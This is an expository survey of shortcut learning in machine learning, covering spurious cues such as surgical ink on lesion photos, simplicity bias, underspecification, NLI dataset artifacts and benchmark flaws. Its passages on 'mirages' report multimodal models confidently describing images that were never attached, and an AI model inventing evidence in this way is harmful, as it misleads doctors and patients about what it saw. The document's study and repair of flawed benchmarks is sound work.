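One study trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a given problem. This case is unusual because we know for certain that some information is irrelevant. Both algorithms look only at which of two candidate solutions is better, not by how much, so stretching the scores unevenly while keeping their order doesn't change how the algorithms behave. A model that used all the standard features had an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems but only 0.23 on stretched versions. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change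 scored 0.45 on both. Testing only on the original problems would have favored the first model, even though it relied on information the algorithms ignore.

But this definition misses cases where the core feature fully determines the answer. No other feature can then add information, so none counts as spurious. In the stars and moons example, shape always gives the right answer, yet the network relied on position.

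Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use a weaker condition that covers such cases. They study models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. T is the task in the instruction, and Z is an irrelevant visual cue, such as the camera's viewpoint. They require only that T and Z are statistically dependent in training, or I_train(T; Z) > 0, where the mutual information I is zero only if T and Z are independent. A robot takes the shortcut if its actions follow Z when they should follow T. To test this with two tasks, they give the robot the instruction for one task and the viewpoint paired with the other in training, and see which task it attempts.

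A learner might therefore use a spurious cue either because the cue adds useful information in training or even though it adds none. These two cases need different explanations.

### When the shortcut is the best rule for the data

Doctors sometimes draw around a suspicious mole with surgical ink. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that relied heavily on these marks to diagnose skin lesions.

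An example with invented numbers shows why a learner would do this. Suppose half the lesions in the training photographs are cancerous. The look of the lesion is the core feature, and it points to the right diagnosis 85% of the time in every clinic. The presence or absence of ink is the spurious cue, and it points to the right diagnosis 95% of the time in the training photographs. Suppose also that the two cues are conditionally independent, so that among lesions with the same diagnosis, those with a misleading look are as likely as the rest to have misleading ink.

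Under these assumptions, the best way to combine the cues is to weight each by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right:

w_look = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

w_ink = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

A cue adds its weight to the total if it points to cancer and subtracts it if it points to a harmless lesion. The best classifier answers "cancer" when the total is above zero. The ink's weight, 2.94, is larger than the 1.73 for the look of the lesion, so the answer always follows the ink. When the cues agree, the answer is right 99% of the time. When they disagree, which happens in 18.5% of the photographs, the ink is right 77% of the time, so following the look of the lesion instead would produce more errors.

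| Where the classifier is used | Ink points the right way | Best classifier for the training data | Look of the lesion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics like those in training | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Clinics where ink is uninformative | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Clinics where ink is reversed | 5% | 5% | 85% |

Ink would become uninformative if the classifier were used before any doctor had examined the patients. With no marks, the classifier would label every lesion harmless and be right about half of them. D'Amour and colleagues expect something like this in practice, since a diagnostic model would be part of the process that produces the marks. Ink would indicate the opposite, a harmless mole, in a clinic that marked the moles its doctors had decided to leave alone. The classifier's accuracy there would fall to 5%, but its average stated probability of being right would fall only from 95% to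 81%, giving little warning of the errors.

The two weights are correct for the training data. More photographs from the same clinics would only confirm them, and no method could beat 95% with these cues. D'Amour and colleagues call such cases structural, because the best rule for the training data conflicts with the best rule for use. The remedy has to come from different training data or from a source other than data. If a fraction q of the training photographs came from clinics with reversed ink, and the classifier couldn't tell the clinics apart, the ink would be right in 0.95 − 0.9q of the pooled photographs. That share would fall below 85% once q passed one ninth, and the best classifier would then always go by the look of the lesion.

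### Simple features and available ones

The ink was the better predictor in training, but networks also take shortcuts when the core feature would work perfectly well. One reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly treated this bias as a benefit that explained why networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how much it can also hurt performance on new data.

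A feature's simplicity can be measured by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes with it. A linear feature needs one cut, with one class above it and the other below. A feature whose classes alternate in five bands needs four. Researchers trained networks on data with a single linear feature and as many as 249 five-band features, each of which predicted the answer perfectly. The networks used only the linear one. Scrambling all the banded features changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence, but scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks to guessing. The same kind of network learned the banded features perfectly well when the linear one was missing, so lack of capacity wasn't the reason they were ignored.

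Shah and colleagues found the same thing with pictures. They joined a handwritten 0 to each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 to each photograph of a truck. Four standard networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the linear feature was right only 95% of the time, while every banded feature was still perfect. The networks relied on the linear feature anyway and got about 95% on test data from the same source. Unlike in the ink example, the networks did not use the rule that best fit the data.

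All of these datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjectured that natural data behave the same way. Counting cuts is also a rather narrow measure of simplicity. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues draw a more general distinction between a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They built datasets in which they could vary the two separately. In one experiment, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong, and the networks favoured the shortcut. Linear models had almost none of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and it was stronger in deeper networks.

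In another experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the correct answer. A standard image network relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was a better predictor. This may be why networks often rely on the background of a photograph, which usually takes up more space than the object.

Hermann and colleagues don't count every use of a shortcut as a fault. They define bias as

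bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best possible classifier,

where reliance measures how far the answers line up with the shortcut and not with the core feature. The ink classifier relies on the ink completely, but so does the best possible classifier for its data, so its bias is zero. A network that ignores a perfect feature in favour of one that is right 95% of the time has a large bias.

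Which shortcuts are available also depends on the learner. The network that relied on position had every unit in its first layer connected to every pixel, so it could add up the brightness in two corners and subtract the brightness in the other two. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over a picture, could not have used this shortcut.

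### Underspecification

If shape and position both predict the labels of the training pictures perfectly, the data give no reason to prefer either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

The problem can arise without a neural network. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can't determine β and D separately. A disease with β = 0.8 and D = 2 grows at 0.3 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. But at the peak, about 8% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and about 58% in the second.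 Fitting this model in the early weeks could produce either forecast, depending on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

To see whether real systems behave like this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a well-known image network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. On average, they classified 75.9% of the usual test pictures correctly, with a spread (one standard deviation) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the spread was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the usual pictures barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

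D'Amour's group found the same with a shortcut in language. They made 100 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, and trained them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the usual test. The group then used sentences whose wording shows whom the pronoun refers to, but where a model could instead guess from whether mostly men or mostly women do the person's job. The correlation between a version's gender leanings and official figures on who does each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions used the stereotype much more than others.

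These results count against the view that the training data alone makes a shortcut inevitable. If it did, two networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way. The results also complicate the conclusion of Geirhos and colleagues that networks always learn the easiest solution. Several solutions may be about equally easy, in which case chance determines which one a network learns.

Gerigk and colleagues found that the choice of model also matters. They trained several robot-control models on the same two tasks, filmed from different viewpoints. One small model, SmolVLA, never took the shortcut of relying on the viewpoint. It generally did worse when they replaced its image-and-language component with one from another system. Even with the replacement that had the best record on general benchmarks, it often relied on the viewpoint. More varied data would probably help all of these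 models, but data can't fully explain the differences between them.

### How a shortcut crowds out the core feature

Simplicity bias was at first mainly an observation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how it arises in one setting, during ordinary training of a two-layer network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The answer depends only on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is useful alone. The third number is the spurious feature, which matches the answer in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The rest are noise.

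Both features start to grow at about the same proportional rate, but the spurious one has a large head start because a single number that matches the answer pushes the network's weights in a consistent direction from the beginning. The network soon gives the right answer a high probability on most examples, and then learns little more from them. With the usual loss function, an example pushes on the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. An example at 99% therefore pushes a fiftieth as hard as one at 50%. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the same explanation for classifiers in general, which is that little pushes them to use core features once the shortcut fits most of the examples.

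LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions are rare enough, the network gets nearly every example that fits the cue right and nearly every exception wrong. This happens even with as many training examples as would have been enough to learn the core feature without the shortcut. "Rare enough" means λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the lists get longer.

For exceptions that stay at a fixed rate they have simulations and a simplified calculation for a single unit, but no full proof. In the calculation, the spurious feature stops growing when its contribution reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 5% exceptions that is 2.94, the same as the weight of the ink. The core feature keeps growing, at a rate of

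2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ),

and eventually overtakes. The rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions and 0.014 with 0.1%, so a cue that almost never fails can delay the core feature about twenty times as long. How rare is too rare must also depend on how hard the core feature is to learn, since Shah's networks ignored their banded features even with a simple feature that was wrong 5% of the time.

In the simulations with enough exceptions, the network learned the core feature and got both kinds of example right. But it never fully lost the spurious feature, which some units still represented while others represented the core feature.

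### Learned but outweighed

A model that follows a shortcut may have learned useful cues that don't change its answers. The ink classifier gives the look of the lesion a weight of 1.73, which affects its confidence but never its answer. Retraining it on photographs in which the ink predicted the diagnosis correctly half the time would reduce the ink's weight to ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. The weight on the lesion's look would stay the same, and the classifier would be right 85% of the time in every clinic.

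*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) applies this idea to neural networks. A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute. The method retrains only this layer, on a small set of examples in which the cue is no longer correlated with the answer. It can work only if the earlier layers already compute the core features.

Retraining only the last layer often helps, but it isn't always enough to make a model robust to spurious correlations. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on realistic medical data and found that it could raise accuracy for the groups the original model handled worst, but that the retrained models were still susceptible to spurious correlations. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*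 (2025) suggests a reason. It divides shortcut learning in vision networks into encoding the spurious feature, which mostly happens in earlier layers, and forgetting the core feature, which mostly happens in later ones. Neither is confined to a single layer. If the layers before the last have already lost part of the core feature, retraining the last layer can't recover it.

Gerigk and colleagues saw something similar inside their robot-control models. In the early layers of every model they examined, the viewpoint pulled the model towards the wrong task. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in the models most prone to shortcuts the correction was weak or even reversed.

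The claim that core features are "learned but outweighed" seems right for many networks, as long as the training data contained enough exceptions to the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof suggests that there may be very little to recover when the cue almost never failed.

### What makes a correlation spurious?

Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, starts from this meaning and describes such correlations as coincidental or caused by an outside variable. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it doesn't hold on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to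 the task (104), does harm (80) or isn't one that a person would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

The causal meaning of "spurious" fits prediction badly. A barometer's correlation with storms is spurious in the statistician's sense, but a falling needle is still a good way to forecast them. Bell and Wang give a similar example. Tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness, even though changing the brightness would not change the tides.

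It works better to ask whether the correlation holds across the intended range of use. A falling barometer needle goes with storms when the barometer hangs on the wall of a house, but not when a hiker carries it, because the needle also falls on the way up a hill in fine weather. The correlation is also no help to anyone who hopes to prevent storms by holding the needle up. Questions about the effects of an action therefore need causal knowledge, and it's easy to miss that a model lacks it. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, point out that a language model can answer such a question from correlation alone and happen to be right. Training that rewards only right answers then reinforces the bad reasoning.

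A cue that is spurious for one purpose can be sound for another. If a hospital manager wants to know which lesions worried the doctors, the ink is the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that could identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the picture. By combining the hospital's identity with its pneumonia rate, the model made reasonably good predictions. Knowing the hospital helps estimate how many of its patients are ill, but it can't distinguish between two patients there, and it doesn't help with patients at a new hospital.

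Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness depends on who is judging is half right. People choose what a predictor is for, and they have to choose the range of conditions in which a correlation should hold, because none would hold in all conceivable data. Bell and Wang rightly complain that researchers seldom say which new conditions they mean. But once someone has named a range, whether the correlation holds throughout it is a question of fact, and that person can be wrong about it.

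The other two complaints, that a model uses cues people don't use and that it causes harm, are separate issues. Requiring models to use only the cues people use would rule out a sound sign of disease that doctors had overlooked, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that in medicine we may want to improve on human judgement. Harm is a serious objection, but a model can cause it even when it predicts accurately. Amazon built a hiring tool that learned from past human decisions and favoured men. If the company's managers had kept deciding as before, the tool might have predicted their choices very accurately, but it would still have been unfair.

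### Shortcuts, lucky rules and stored answers

A learner picks up a shortcut because the cue worked in its data, so its success on similar cases isn't luck. The novice, by contrast, copied his formula from a poster. His formula's errors grow with the width of the swing, whereas a learner using a shortcut gives whatever answer the cue indicates, even when it is wrong. When Gerigk and colleagues switched the viewpoints, the robots that relied on them reached for the bowl that belonged to the other task. The ink classifier likewise scored 5%, where guessing would score 50%, and being wrong so consistently requires a cue that carries information about the answer.

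Predictor B will be right about new pendulums as long as the workshop keeps buying its stock in the same way, so a shortcut can pass a test on held-back cases. A lookup table, such as predictor C, can pass only if the test repeats cases from training, because it has no answer for any other pendulum.

A network can combine a shortcut with memorised answers. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes models that fit most of their training examples with a spurious cue and then overfit to the exceptions. Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature is probably an example. The networks classified between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, more than the simple feature alone would allow, but only about 95% of the test examples. They had apparently memorised most of the exceptions in the training data, which didn't help them with new ones.

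## Why shortcuts make models look capable on benchmarks

The ink classifier scored 95% on photographs from clinics like those in its training data. Someone who saw only that score would probably think it could recognise skin cancer, reasoning roughly like this:

1. The model scores 95% on a test of diagnosing skin lesions.
2. A person who scored 95% on that test would be able to recognise skin cancer.
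3. So the model can recognise skin cancer.

A person who scores 95% can probably recognise skin cancer, but only because someone who can't has hardly any other way to score that high. They would have to notice that ink goes with cancer and study a great many labelled photographs to learn how reliable the correlation is. A network trained on such photographs picks up the correlation without anyone noticing it.

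Suppose you think a candidate, whether a person or a model, is as likely to have some ability as not, and that 90% of candidates with the ability pass an exam. If only 1% of people without the ability pass, the odds that a person who passes has it are 90 to 1. If 60% of models without the ability pass by using cues that people overlook, the odds for a model that passes are only 3 to 2.

### Why a held-back test doesn't help

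A random split leaves the cue in both the training and test data, as with the second horse trained on von Osten's questions. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a collection of Urdu news articles in which the fake ones average 117 words and the real ones 35. Haroon trained a language model on 80% of the collection and tested it on the rest, where the fake articles were also longer. The model scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms. On a second collection, where real and fake articles are both about 165 words long, it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although only half were.

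Length is easy to check, but other cues are harder to find and remove. *Fake and Real News*, a popular English collection, takes all its real articles from the news agency Reuters and its fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Models routinely score above 0.98 on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that a classifier given only each article's subject label scored a perfect 1.000, because real and fake articles never share a label. After Verma removed the labels, the Reuters name and the duplicate articles, a classifier using the remaining text still scored 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 most predictive words only lowered the score to 0.93, because the classifier was mostly recognising Reuters' writing style.

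Verma also trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, a split that researchers often recommend as more realistic. The results barely changed, since the publishers had kept their house styles. On a collection of fact-checked political statements, none of Verma's models beat a baseline that always gave the most common answer. Those statements average 18 words, compared with about 415 for the articles, so length may explain part of the failure.

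A larger neural network scored 0.999 on the random split, against 0.991 for Verma's best simple classifier, but it did worse than the classifier on articles about new topics. Anyone choosing between them by benchmark score would have picked the network, which relied more on the shortcut.

### Reading half of each question

Researchers ran into this problem in natural language inference in 2018. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis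 of each kind.

The workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits, such as often using a negative to contradict a premise. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the words that most strongly indicate a contradiction in SNLI. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI it scored 52 to 54%, against a baseline of 35%.

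This is a partial-input test, which leaves out something the task is supposed to require. The task here is to compare two sentences, so a system that sees only one of them can't be doing it. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran this kind of test on ten datasets and argued that researchers should report the result whenever they release a new dataset. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways when language models wrote the datasets instead of crowd workers.

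A partial-input test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that models given the full input use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got them right. The best of three models given the full input scored 86.8% overall, but 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The overall score therefore overstated the model's ability, though 72.7% is still far above chance.

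McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested directly for three other shortcuts, all of which make a model answer "entails" too readily:

| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Example where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" / "The judge thanked the lawyer" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The lawyer beside the judge sneezed" / "The judge sneezed" |
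| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase inside it | "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" / "The judge slept" |

In ordinary data these rules are usually right, because people seldom write a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS with many examples where the rules fail. It separates the cue from the right answer to see which one the predictor follows, as Pfungst did in the trials where he stayed bent over. Models trained on MultiNLI did very badly on HANS, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time.

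### Answering questions about missing images

Doctors and patients already use models that accept images as well as text. The obvious partial-input test for these models is to leave out the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, began by sending models 200 questions that refer to an image, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90 to 100% for most of them. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, reports similar behaviour in 14 models, at rates of 57 to 75%.

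Asadi's group calls such an answer a mirage. Mirages that were usually wrong would add little to a model's benchmark scores, so the group tested four models with and without images on six well-known benchmarks, three of them medical. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy with images. On individual benchmarks they kept 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the high end.

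These percentages overstate the problem, because they give models credit for chance. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 70% with images and tossed a coin without them would "keep" 71% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues give enough detail about three other benchmarks to subtract what guessing would earn, which is 20% on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and 25% on MMMU-Pro (university subjects):

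| Model and benchmark | With images | Without images | Accuracy kept | Kept after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

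Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, which also conflicts with the paper's claim that every model scored more without images than the images added. But even the lowest figure in the last column means that a quarter of the apparent skill at reading microscope images didn't require the images.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. It did better without the warning in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers think the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it acts as if an image were there, and stops using them when told to guess. But the warning might also just make the model more hesitant, and they accept that they haven't identified the mechanism. Whatever the cause, designers who screen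 their questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it can answer without the image.

Their most striking result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They took a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists wasn't quite fair, since the model had been trained on questions from this benchmark and the radiologists presumably hadn't practised on them. Still, the model outscored radiologists on questions about X-rays without being able to read X-rays, which a person surely couldn't do.

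### Clues in the answer choices

Some of the hidden patterns may be in the list of possible answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Many just ask for the diagnosis. GPT-5 scored 66% with the pictures and 38% without them, while guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o had the lowest score without pictures, 3%, because it usually declined to answer, which was the more sensible response.

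Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answers with answers from unrelated questions. GPT-5's score without the picture fell as they replaced more of them, and reached 20% when they had replaced all four. So the original wrong answers had been helping it find the right one. Perhaps it had seen some sets of options in training, or some diagnoses are more often correct when they appear with certain others.

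People use such clues too, and guides to writing exams have warned for decades that the longest option is often right and that options with "always" or "never" are often wrong. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models gain from clues like these. They took 306 questions in which the right answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and made small edits to remove that difference without changing the medical content or the correct answer. Average accuracy across 17 model set-ups fell by 6.6 percentage points. It fell by 3.5 points when they toned down absolute wording in the wrong answers, and by 4.8 when they removed a difference in how the options described locations or directions.

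This is better evidence than a drop in score between two different tests, because each edited question has an unedited version. In the 306 questions about length, models chose the edited wrong answers 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder, errors should have spread over all the wrong answers.

### Patterns a model could learn from the test

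Testing a model without the image shows what it can already do from the text alone, but not what it could learn to do by training on similar questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers measure this before they release a benchmark. They split the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it.

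They compared these scores with what the same text-only model, Qwen2-7B, achieved before training:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (rooms on video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (objects in photographs) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

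VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which left strong regularities. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that ask whether some books or another object is closer to the camera, the books are closer. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, the untrained model scored 25.5, barely above its score on MMStar, but training added 13.6 points, compared with 5.4 on MMStar. A benchmark can therefore seem safe in an ordinary test without images and still contain patterns that a model could learn.

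Brown and colleagues also show how learning shortcuts can look like progress. They trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates as VSI-Bench, and its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Its score without the video rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, so the gain is weak evidence that the model got better at understanding space.

### Repairing the benchmarks

To repair three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left only 23 to 26% of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's score then fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA and from 65.5% to 41.1% on MedXpertQA-MM, but only from 76.0% to 67.1% on MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

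The 15.4% score is not a reliable measure of GPT-5.1's real ability. If three models guessed independently among five options without the image, at least one would be right about 49% of the time, so the method would delete nearly half the questions in a perfect benchmark. Each model's answer without the image is also wrong on every question that remains, so a model gets a question wrong whenever seeing the image doesn't change its answer. This is how it can score below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi's group recommends using the cleaned versions only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

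Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters aimed at the predictable questions. The trained video model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. As a control, they removed 54% of the questions at random, and the gap stayed at 12.4. The filters had therefore removed questions that were more predictable than a random selection.

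Wang and colleagues combined deletion with rewriting. They measured models on six medical benchmarks, and then built a set of 1,000 questions from three of them, keeping less than a quarter of the candidates:

| What the model receives | Six original benchmarks | Repaired set |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
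| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

Adding the image to the question and options raises accuracy by less than 9 points on the original benchmarks and by 21 on the repaired set. But the drop in accuracy with the full input, from 62.6% to 26.6%, doesn't measure how much shortcuts had inflated the score, because Wang's group also selected questions for difficulty and dependence on the image. They traced 29 of the 70 errors they examined on the repaired set mainly to faults in the questions or data. Models also did slightly better with the question left out, which is odd. The researchers call the set "shortcut-mitigated" and don't claim it is free of shortcuts.

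### Results from later in 2026

Newer models do better on such tests, but the problem hasn't gone away. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 286 questions with images from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 79% correctly. Without the images it still answered 68% correctly, which is above the exam's pass mark of 60%. On a separate set of text questions, it picked the right answer 43% of the time when given only the answer choices.

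The researchers also classified the questions by how much they depend on the image. On the 140 that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54% without it and 74% with it. On the others, the image raised its score only from 81% to 84%.

Images, like the text in these tests, can contain misleading cues. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests models on computer-drawn scenes in which the flat picture suggests the right answer to exactly half the questions and the wrong answer to the other half. One question is whether a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. A cube closer to the camera can look wider than the gap even when it's narrower. On the medium-difficulty scenes, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the picture suggested the right answer and 61% when it suggested the wrong one. For questions about fitting through gaps, its accuracy on the misleading half was only 33%,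 worse than a coin toss, though it rose to 57% when Dan let the model reason for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

With randomly placed objects, the flat picture suggests the right answer in 82 to 99% of cases for four of the five relations that Dan tested. GPT-5.5 scored 78.5% on Dan's balanced set, but its accuracy rates would give it about 92% on a benchmark where the flat picture suggested the right answer 90% of the time. All three models got at least 99% right when Dan gave them the objects' coordinates and a precise definition of each relation, so their errors came from working out the layout from the picture, not from a poor grasp of geometry.

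### Fluent explanations

Models usually explain their answers, and the explanations make a high score more convincing. When a radiologist describes a shadow in the lower left lung and then names a disease, you can be fairly sure they looked at the X-ray, because inventing the description would take effort and the result would probably be wrong. A language model can write such a description just as easily without an image. GPT-5 wrote a report in the standard format, with findings on the heart, lungs and blood vessels, when asked about a chest X-ray that nobody had attached. When Asadi and colleagues asked about a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 said it showed kidney tissue and cited the filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it showed heart muscle and cited the branching fibres.

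An explanation is evidence that a model used the image only if the model would have been less likely to write it without the image. Asadi's group found no noticeable difference between the descriptions that models gave with and without images. Even the small text-only model's explanations of X-rays were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. People therefore make the same mistake twice when they interpret both a model's score and its explanation as they would a person's, and the two seem to confirm each other. A correct answer with a detailed account of the evidence looks much less like luck or a trick than a correct answer alone.

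Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't guarantee that it uses the image more, either. On the 140 Polish exam questions that depend mainly on the image, reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers from 60 to 76 without the image, but only from 101 to 103 with it. Reasoning mainly helped the model work out answers from the text. These are small numbers from one model, and Dan's result with GPT-5.5 suggests that reasoning can sometimes help a model resist a misleading picture.

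### How much of the score is deserved?

Part of what a model scores without images reflects real medical knowledge. Doctors would also do better than chance before seeing a scan, using the patient's age and symptoms and their knowledge of which diseases are common. In the clinical cases that Gu and colleagues took from the medical journal *JAMA*, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score only from 87% to 83%, probably because the written histories are so detailed. The 83% could reasonably count as evidence that GPT-5 can diagnose from a written history. Even a high score from the answer choices alone may partly reflect knowledge, because some of the Polish questions ask which statement is false, and a well-informed reader can spot a false statement without seeing the question.

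Knowledge can't explain why models choose a wrong answer more often when it is lengthened, but that effect was only 6.6 points, on questions chosen because they contained the clue. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the rest of the score without images comes from knowledge and how much from quirks of the benchmarks. The split hardly matters for a claim that a model can read X-rays, because a model that relies only on how common each disease is, like the pneumonia model that recognised the hospital, can't tell apart two patients with the same written history.

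A better objection is that a model that can use a shortcut may not need it. If a question's text and image each contain a clue, a model that answers correctly without the image might still use the image when it has it. On the 140 Polish questions, GPT-5.6 Sol got 76 right without the image and 103 with it. So the image must have turned at least 27 wrong answers into right ones, and the model may have been able to answer all 103 from the image. Asadi's group accepts this and doesn't claim that models never use images.

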